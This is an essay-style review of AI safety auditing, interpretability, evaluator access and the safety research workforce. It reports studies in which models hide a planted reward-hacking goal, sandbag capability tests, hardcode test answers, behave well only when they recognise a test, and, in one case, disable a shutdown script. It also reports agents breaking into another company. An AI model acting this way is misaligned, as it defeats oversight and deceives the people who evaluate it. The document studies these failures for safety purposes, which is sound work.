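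Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only outputs will miss too much. A model accepts so many inputs that auditors can try only a tiny share of them and have to guess which ones matter. Gradients make the search much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to find twenty words that will break a model's safeguards, each chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about a million ways to change one word. An auditor who sees only outputs has to test these changes one by one, but one with gradients can get a rough estimate of every change's effect from a single calculation, then test the most promising few.

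Black-box tests can also mislead. An auditor who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A hiring system might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while reasoning in a biased way.

Companies worry that outsiders with full access could leak a model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the company's machines without being able to copy the weights. This would give auditors nearly all the benefits of white-box access.

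*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box audits because they show how the system would behave, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than stronger access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues show that white-box access makes more tests possible, but a company or regulator can't tell from this how many more faults auditors would find.

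### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can measure this by hiding a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues further trained a model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking and to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

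One technique from that study works without any view of the model's internals. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, where it has learned to keep its secret. An auditor can instead make it write the user's next message, which may reveal things the model would not say as the assistant. To think of this technique, a researcher still needs to know how developers train chat models.

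Four teams are too few to measure the value of access. If three of four succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would still be the one with the least access a quarter of the time. Teams also differ in skill, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer.

Another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities (sandbagging). Black-box access was not enough to identify these models. This fits the idea that whether auditors need inside access depends on the fault they are looking for, since they can notice little in the answers of a model that consistently hides an ability.

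### AI agents as auditors

AI agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times without remembering the previous answer. For *AuditBench*, a project by Anthropic and outside collaborators, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such agents to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

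The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In every run it could chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of target and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
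|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from another auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. White-box tools, which do use them, helped on some targets. When models had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Against the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

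The agent often failed to use what its tools gave it. Without a helper model, it didn't use the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs where the tool was available. When the researchers adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. One target model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool found internal patterns related to the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy. White-box access therefore doesn't remove the need for able researchers, because somebody still has to guess what a clue means.

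Knowing how a model was trained would have helped the agent decide whether to try the text-continuation tool. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results probably understate what a skilled person could do with white-box tools, since the auditor was a small model working alone. But the test may also have been too easy, because the researchers planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which tends to leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually. All the main results come from versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

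### What interpretability can deliver

The value of white-box access also depends on how much researchers can understand with it. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it had turned to narrower problems and that even near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

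Part of the team's disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. A sparse autoencoder takes a model's activations *x* at one moment and rewrites them as a sum of features *f*:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …

Most of the amounts *a* are zero, so only a few features are present at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a programming error. The DeepMind team measured progress by how closely the sum matched the original activations and how few features it used. The team later decided that it had learned little from these measures, because nobody knew how close the match had to be for the features to be useful.

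The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. The team still considers the method powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, including a hidden goal, but no longer thinks it deserves so much of the field's effort.

Anthropic had more success with a simpler technique when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%. However, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used activation steering to weaken this recognition. Researchers usually make the steering vector by comparing the activations from two contrasting sets of prompts. In this case it would represent the difference between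 situations that look like tests and situations that don't:

*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(ordinary use)

Subtracting the vector partly suppressed the recognition, and Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved about 8% of the time. An outside evaluator who ran the same tests without access to activations would have seen a perfect score and needed another way to find out what it meant. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method, despite years of work on them.

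In another case, studying the model's outputs was enough. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers found confusion in the model's written reasoning about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. They recommend using complicated methods only when simple ones fail.

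Critics think this approach gives up too much. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that major scientific discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around a measurable task. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who must beat black-box methods on a score will keep whatever raises the score, even if it explains nothing. It also warns that tools that put activations into words can describe thoughts the model never had. The DeepMind team accepts that some interpretability researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

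The post also says that exploratory work takes more research taste (skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing) and describes Lindsey's team as unusually successful at it. Another commenter, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, blamed the field's "genius worship culture" for keeping the approach dominant for so long. Open-ended work on a model's internals probably rewards talent, but admiration for a few talented people may also have kept others from checking whether their approach was working.

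### What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

According to Casper and colleagues, as far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside evaluators of the leading closed models had received only black-box access and limited documentation. Developers have since shown evaluators much more, though mostly about how the companies train, test and manage models. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees.

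Such access can be enough to find serious weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's next risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR needed skill in statistics and argument to find these faults, but it did not need to look inside a model.

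Demand for closer access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated and spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Limited time, as well as limited access, constrained their investigation.

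In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because evidence about a model's risks can overlap with trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

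Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give some of Apollo's terms. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.

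| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Relevant code, data and training results for agreed models and periods |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
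| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Goodfire will use interpretability to analyse OpenAI's models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but its findings will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers.

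Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly want more contact with its staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

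These complaints make sense given how evaluators find faults. A company has far more records than six evaluators can read, but an employee can tell them which training run went wrong. METR has proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Anthropic also expects its evaluators to have deep expertise, including in how a test can fail when a model only pretends to be aligned.

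### Putting safety methods into production

Evaluators don't learn how to change the product just by having employee-like access. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, reported after interviews with employers in late 2025 that frontier developers treat safety research and its implementation as separate jobs. Researchers explore and test new ideas, which implementation engineers then turn into parts of a system that millions of people may use.

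Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model refuse more requests for help with weapons. In an experiment, she can report only the higher refusal rate. The engineer who puts the method into use has to make sure that the model still answers a chemistry student, follows long instructions, writes working code and gets its facts right. If the method damages any of these, he has to adjust or drop it. He also has to fit it into a large body of code that many other people are changing.

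According to the MATS interviews, nobody can study this work outside a frontier developer. It requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to learn. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the code and the standards it has to meet.

This evidence is about how companies hire and comes from impressions gathered in interviews. It doesn't prove that outsiders couldn't learn the work if they had a realistic place to practise. Some interviewees suggested having trainees work on large shared codebases, which might teach general engineering skills even though it couldn't reproduce a particular company's systems. Still, a safety method may take a long time to be adopted if its inventor knows nothing about production and no experienced engineer has time for it, and hiring more gifted researchers would not remove that delay.

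### Whether designers make systems safe as they build them

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that the people who design AI systems make them safe as they build them. On this view, good engineers treat safety as one of the requirements of a working system, and people who only study safety have much less to contribute.

The split between research and production gives this position some support. Designers choose the data, the rewards and the architecture, so they can correct a fault at its source. Outside evaluators may discover the same fault months later, and then have to persuade the designers to act. The people who build a product probably have the knowledge and a commercial reason to fix faults that appear in ordinary use, such as a chatbot inventing sources.

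It is harder to rely on designers to prevent rare failures. In *Defining alignment research*, which compares alignment with computer security, Ngo accepts that highly principled capabilities research could in theory help with alignment. In practice, he argues, designers face strong pressure to accept worse behaviour in rare cases in return for better performance on average. A customer will notice a slower or less helpful model every day, but may never see the failure that a safeguard prevents. Similarly, California's attorney general alleged in a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, though OpenAI's case may turn out to be unusual.

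Safety specialists can work at the company whose model they study, as did the people who discovered why Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score of 0%. They had access to the model's activations, and their job was to doubt good results. An engineer whose main task was to improve the model might have had the same access and been pleased with the score.

Specialists also lack a complete method. Attacking a model finds only the failures the attacker can produce, and Ngo thinks proving a model safe in any important respect would first take major research breakthroughs.

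## Who does safety research and who does capabilities research

In a September 2025 headcount of technical safety workers, only about one in seven worked for a frontier developer. The rest were at nonprofits, universities, start-ups and government institutes. A later count of conference papers suggests that the headcount missed many people who now publish on safety.

### Counting people

The headcount covered safety organisations found with Google and an AI research tool, and estimated the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each after a visit to its website. An FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers count as one. It listed 70 technical organisations, of which 68 were still active, with about 620 FTEs. The UK's AI Security Institute had 50, Anthropic 40, METR 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Another 45 organisations, with 489 FTEs, worked on policy, governance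 and advocacy.

The author fitted a curve to the technical figures and found growth of 21% a year, which would double the workforce about every three and a half years. However, the list gives only one size for each organisation, and the curve seems to apply that size to every year since the organisation began. DeepMind, for example, would be counted as having 30 safety researchers when it was founded in 2010. This would overstate the field's early size and understate its growth. The same author's 2022 estimate of 300 technical FTEs implies growth of about 27% a year since then, although the two estimates used different lists.

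The count has errors in both directions. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. The policy list credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 FTEs, but an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. An academic critic expected the omissions to matter more, because many university researchers work on safety outside self-described safety organisations. He also suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. The author agreed that the count actually measures how many people work at AI safety organisations.

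### Counting papers

In 2026, another team counted papers instead. The researchers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Based on its title and abstract, each paper was placed in one of four classes: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers. The last column of the table is calculated from the team's figures.

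| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

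The team then searched the full texts for links to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the team could retrieve (16%) had one. The team estimates that its search misses about 10% of affiliations. Even with a correction for these misses, and if all 45 papers the team could not retrieve had a link, nearly four fifths of the 2026 papers would have none.

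Most researchers who publish safety papers at these conferences therefore seem to work outside the organisations the headcount was meant to cover. Those organisations publish more each year, but other researchers have increased their output much faster. The team concludes that improving the work of researchers already interested in safety may now be more useful than recruiting more of them.

However, the paper count probably overstates the outsiders' share of all safety research. University researchers need conference papers for their careers, while safety organisations publish much of their work as reports, preprints and blog posts. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they told him that everyone they wanted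 to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy.

The classification is also uncertain because the model classified papers by subject, which doesn't show whether their authors aimed to prevent harm. The team wanted to score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models did this badly and that people could disagree too.

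Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) make up 73% of safety papers, and researchers in most of these areas get quick feedback from experiments. Scheming and deception, agent foundations, AI control and deliberately misaligned test models make up about 3%. Some of that gap reflects where people publish, but growth at the conferences has mostly been in problems that people with ordinary machine-learning training can take up.

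*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* predicted that university researchers would eventually do far more safety work than the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. That prediction looks right by number of papers. A commenter on the essay accepted that the movement's share was small but doubted that most of the academic work mattered much for aligning very advanced AI. They would still have preferred the movement's contributions from the previous ten years to everyone else's. That disagreement is about the value of the work, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

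### The claim of 300 to 1

People often say there are 300 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. The figure comes from Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He took an existing estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, noted that 30,000 people had attended the ICML conference in 2021, and guessed that at least 100,000 people worldwide did research on machine learning or AI. Dividing 100,000 by 300 gives about 333.

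The 300 are people who work full time on one kind of problem, while the 100,000 are everyone in machine learning, including people who detect tumours in scans or forecast electricity demand. Ngo objects to such comparisons on the grounds that most machine-learning research advances neither alignment nor general AI. The ratio would be about 33 to 1 if a tenth of the 100,000 worked on making AI more capable in general, and about 3 to 1 if one in a hundred did. Aschenbrenner did not estimate that fraction, so his figure reflects the size of the whole field and is weak evidence of how many people are working towards more powerful general systems.

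He also said that OpenAI had about 400 employees, about seven of whom were on its scalable alignment team. That is about 57 employees for each team member. This comparison leaves out researchers in other fields, but the 400 employees still include lawyers, salespeople, and safety researchers on other teams.

In 2023, when Aschenbrenner wrote, the conferences accepted 65 other papers for every safety paper, and by 2026 they accepted 11. Many of the other papers are on ethics, reliability or narrow applications, so these ratios also overstate how many capabilities researchers there are for each safety researcher. The imbalance at these conferences has still become much smaller since 2023.

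A commenter on *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* found the ratio hopeful, because it meant that humanity had not yet seriously tried to solve alignment. The same commenter told newcomers not to worry much about accidentally advancing capabilities, since one more person among 100,000 is "a drop in the bucket". That advice is weaker if Ngo is right that a few thousand people produce most of the progress towards general AI, because one very able person can then make a noticeable difference to it.

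### Fellowships

Many people enter technical safety research through a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which a newcomer does a research project under an experienced mentor. MATS is one of the best known. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. That is more than three times the technical workforce in the 2025 headcount.

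Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the review author's then-unpublished research. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. Yet many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for.

A low acceptance rate does not show that a programme picks the best people. According to the review, even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with how well they later do the job. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places, and the correlation between their selection scores and their later performance is 0.5, with both following bell curves. On average, the programme would admit only about 6 of the 30 applicants who would have done best. Random selection would admit about one of them, so the process is useful, but it still rejects most of the strongest applicants. Reviewers with thousands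 of applications may do worse, because they have little time for each.

MATS reports that 80% of fellows who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. But MATS said in 2024 that it mostly looks for people who are already "90 percent of the way there", so many fellows might have found such work anyway. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that MATS's prestige may also make its alumni more employable than those of other programmes.

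### Three kinds of researcher

In early 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people about the researchers the field needed and sorted those researchers into three types. Connectors think of new research directions that join theory to experiments, Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. MATS gave Christiano as an example of a Connector and Neel Nanda as an example of an Iterator.

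| Type | How employers recognise one | Demand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Long conversations, usually over weeks, with several experts | Low, except for people with a strong record |
| Iterator | Published papers, code and timed programming tests | High at almost every kind of organisation |
| Amplifier | Experience of managing people or projects | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff |

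Connectors are the closest of the three to the rare people Yudkowsky thinks alignment needs, and few employers wanted one. One interviewee said that plenty of people had big ideas but few of the ideas were good. Employers hiring an Amplifier added that people with strong research vision often seemed less willing to compromise.

Employers' low demand for Connectors doesn't show that the field needs few of them. A small organisation usually forms around one founder's idea and then hires people to test it, so it has little use for a second founder. A commenter on the 2024 results compared the survey to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If an important research direction has no organisation yet, no employer will advertise for someone to start it.

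MATS Research interviewed 23 employers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and found that Iterators were still the most sought after. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. MATS also thought that training people to set research agendas might be worth more than training people to work on existing ones. Both sets of interviews record impressions, mostly from existing organisations, and nobody has checked how accurate the 2024 predictions were.

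### The shortage of mentors

Christiano and Shah both said in 2022 that experienced people had too little time to supervise newcomers, and the 2025 interviews suggest that this is still one of the main limits on the field. MATS Research found that even organisations with money to hire often could not take on junior researchers, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few well. If each mentor took five fellows a year, 2,000 fellows would need 400 mentors, or about two thirds of the technical workforce in the 2025 headcount.

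Some large organisations had the opposite problem. They had enough senior staff to supervise more people, but internal limits on hiring. Managers can also be scarcer than ideas. In 2024, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that manager was the most important role the team was trying to fill. MATS staff estimated that each manager allows a team to take on five to ten more Iterators.

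A field that is short of supervisors will prefer people who need little supervision. Employers told MATS that they looked for researchers who could choose their own problems and contribute at once. A newcomer who would become excellent after two years of guidance may lose a job to someone who is already fairly good. High hiring standards are therefore weak evidence that safety research needs exceptional people, since they may only reflect a lack of time to train others.

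### Whether selection finds calibre or familiarity

The employers in the 2025 interviews gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from someone they trusted, ahead of degrees, interviews and even publications. This is sensible because a colleague can see how a person chooses a problem, reacts to a failed experiment and works without instructions. They learned little from university references, and one complaint was that every professor calls their students brilliant. Even three months could be too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

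But a reference also depends on who a person knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Two equally able people can have very different chances if only one has lived near the field's offices in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Hiring this way will usually avoid bad appointments, but it will also overlook good people who have never worked with anyone the employer trusts.

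A separate set of 25 interviews points to a stronger bias towards familiarity. The interviewers talked to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and 7 people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. Five of the seven described questions about a candidate's values that really tested knowledge of the community, such as which events the candidate had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. Three organisations found it hard to judge qualifications from other fields. One candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

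Most of these professionals came from policy, law, operations and similar careers, so their experience may not carry over to research jobs. Many had also responded to an article about the field's hiring problems, which probably attracted people with complaints. One organisation found that candidates with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Employers therefore sometimes have reasons other than favouritism to distrust a long career.

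Trial work is probably the fairest test, because outsiders can take it too. Some employers suggested replacing three-month fellowships with four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. MATS's employers also wanted mentors to rate every fellow on the same qualities, such as research taste, speed and independence. That would make references easier to compare but help only people who had already won a fellowship.

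Selection probably finds Iterators better than Connectors. A stranger can see how fast a programmer works or how much an experimenter produces, but judging someone's original ideas takes long conversations with the few people who already have standing in the field, and they may mark down a candidate for disagreeing with them. If the hardest problems need an unusual kind of mind, current methods are worst at finding the people who matter most. Missing many good applicants does little harm if ordinary talent is enough, because the field has far more of them than it can supervise.

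### Movement and pay

Some researchers move between safety and capabilities work. Amodei, for example, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and went on to run a frontier developer. Others have left developers for organisations that check them. Christiano left OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and, as Transformer reported in 2025, became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and its founder and several of its researchers had worked at frontier developers.

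Some people leave for work their former colleagues oppose. After three people from one forecasting organisation joined a start-up, a commenter accused them of using what they had learned there to profit from faster AI development. The commenter thought such moves would make safety organisations less willing to hire people who worry less about the risks, or to share information with them. That would be a loss, because colleagues who disagree help catch mistakes.

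Companies pay researchers much more than universities do. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. The most sought-after capabilities researchers can earn far more than that median. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was describing a rival's offers. Neither figure compares safety and capabilities staff at the same company, so they don't show whether a researcher would earn more by changing teams.

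Researchers join companies for access to models as well as for money. Krueger said many think they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some employees reported having little more access than academics. Researchers who join a company may also lose some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee said policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Even a very able, well-paid safety researcher may therefore avoid the questions that matter most to outsiders.

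### Whether safety-minded people should take capabilities jobs

Some people who worry about AI take capabilities jobs because they expect the company would otherwise hire someone else, perhaps someone who cares less about safety. A critic replied that few people really advance the most capable models, and that the best candidate for such a job is often much better than the second best.

The critic's point gets stronger as the researcher gets better. Suppose the best candidate would produce ten units of progress a year. Taking the job speeds up AI by one unit if the runner-up would produce nine, but by five if the runner-up would produce only five. The excuse that somebody else would do nearly the same work is reasonable for an ordinary engineer but not for an exceptional one, so people who believe that rare talent determines scientific progress have the least reason to accept it.

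There are other reasons to take a job at a frontier developer, even on a safety team with little influence. An employee can see what the company is doing and use that knowledge later. Capabilities researchers may also take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with a colleague who is worried. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and they depend on the employee still having the same concerns after years at the company.

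*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that even safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good. On this view, safety researchers cannot keep up as engineers make the models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. Safety methods also have commercial uses, and a report of a dangerous ability may give a colleague the idea of developing it.

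The argument is strongest for work that a company would otherwise have done late or badly, and weaker for evaluations that lead a company to delay a release. It also assumes that outsiders could protect the public just as well without help from inside the company, but many of the tests and repairs described in the previous section needed access that only the developer could give.

### A close-knit community with shared funders

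Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) uses the sociology of science to examine how a community within AI safety decides what counts as knowledge. Its members came to the field through effective altruism, longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority) and the study of threats to humanity's existence. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these overlapping groups have become one community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge strengthen each other.

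Ahmed and colleagues examine web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. A student might read a book about superintelligence in a university club, get career advice from the same network, take a job at an AI company and then read the network's forums to learn which problems matter. Each step can be reasonable, but the student never has to persuade someone who began with different assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues also describe how cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's fund expanded the community in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

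Transformer found similar ties at the end of 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Donors close to effective altruism also paid for much of the training of new researchers. Many people in the field had friends, partners or former colleagues at the companies they studied. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer is unlikely to have exaggerated these ties out of hostility.

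Critics worry that such a community will agree too easily. Some compare research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established conferences and reinvent known methods. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

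Defenders of the field's forums point to their speed, since they can give detailed criticism within days. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Formal review in computer science is also poor, and some overworked reviewers leave it to ChatGPT. But forum critics who share an author's assumptions will miss some mistakes that a slower outside reviewer would catch.

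The community can answer the criticism better by pointing to the recent spread of safety research than by pointing to speed. If at least three quarters of the 2026 conference papers have no known link to the community's organisations or funders, the criticism no longer applies to most people who publish on safety. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next most common philanthropic funder, but those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total.

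This reply addresses authorship, but the critics are also concerned with influence. Members of the community still run many of the fellowships, evaluate the leading models and hold safety jobs at the companies. Co-authorship would be a better test of whether the newcomers are independent. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses co-authorship in this way because citations are a noisier sign of engagement between researchers.

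Even researchers with no such ties may follow the community's choice of subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Interpretability is now the largest subject in the paper count, at 657.

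## What safety teams of different kinds have achieved

Safety organisations have chosen their people in very different ways. MIRI looked for unusual mathematicians, OpenAI put its chief scientist in charge of a team of machine-learning experts, and fellowships rely on supervised newcomers. Their records are a rough test of how much a team's ability matters, because the teams also differed in money, computing power and the difficulty of the problems they chose.

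### MIRI's mathematicians

MIRI's original aim was almost the opposite of its present one. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it built communities of people interested in the risks of AI, and in 2013 it made the mathematical theory of agents a main focus.

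In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. In his example, a child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may ask what happens when we subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer, but Georg Cantor and later mathematicians developed clearer concepts that any student can now learn. MIRI wanted to clarify ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a task in the same way, before anyone built a system powerful enough to make the confusion dangerous.

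Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the institute had previously known how to speed up this work only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. New staff also needed almost the same research taste as existing staff.

The mathematicians produced real theorems. One concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle. It states that if a formal system can prove "a proof of *P* would make *P* true", the system can also prove *P*. Let *P* be "both programs cooperate":

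1. If a proof of *P* exists, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so *P* is true.
2. The programs can follow this reasoning themselves, so they can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true.
3. By Löb's theorem they can prove *P*, and both cooperate.

Another result, logical induction, gives a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Both results describe idealised reasoners, and neither is a method for training neural networks. Soares expected most people outside MIRI to find the work academically interesting but of no practical use. He also accepted that, for now, people would have to judge the work's progress mostly by abstract argument, so MIRI had little outside feedback on whether it was succeeding.

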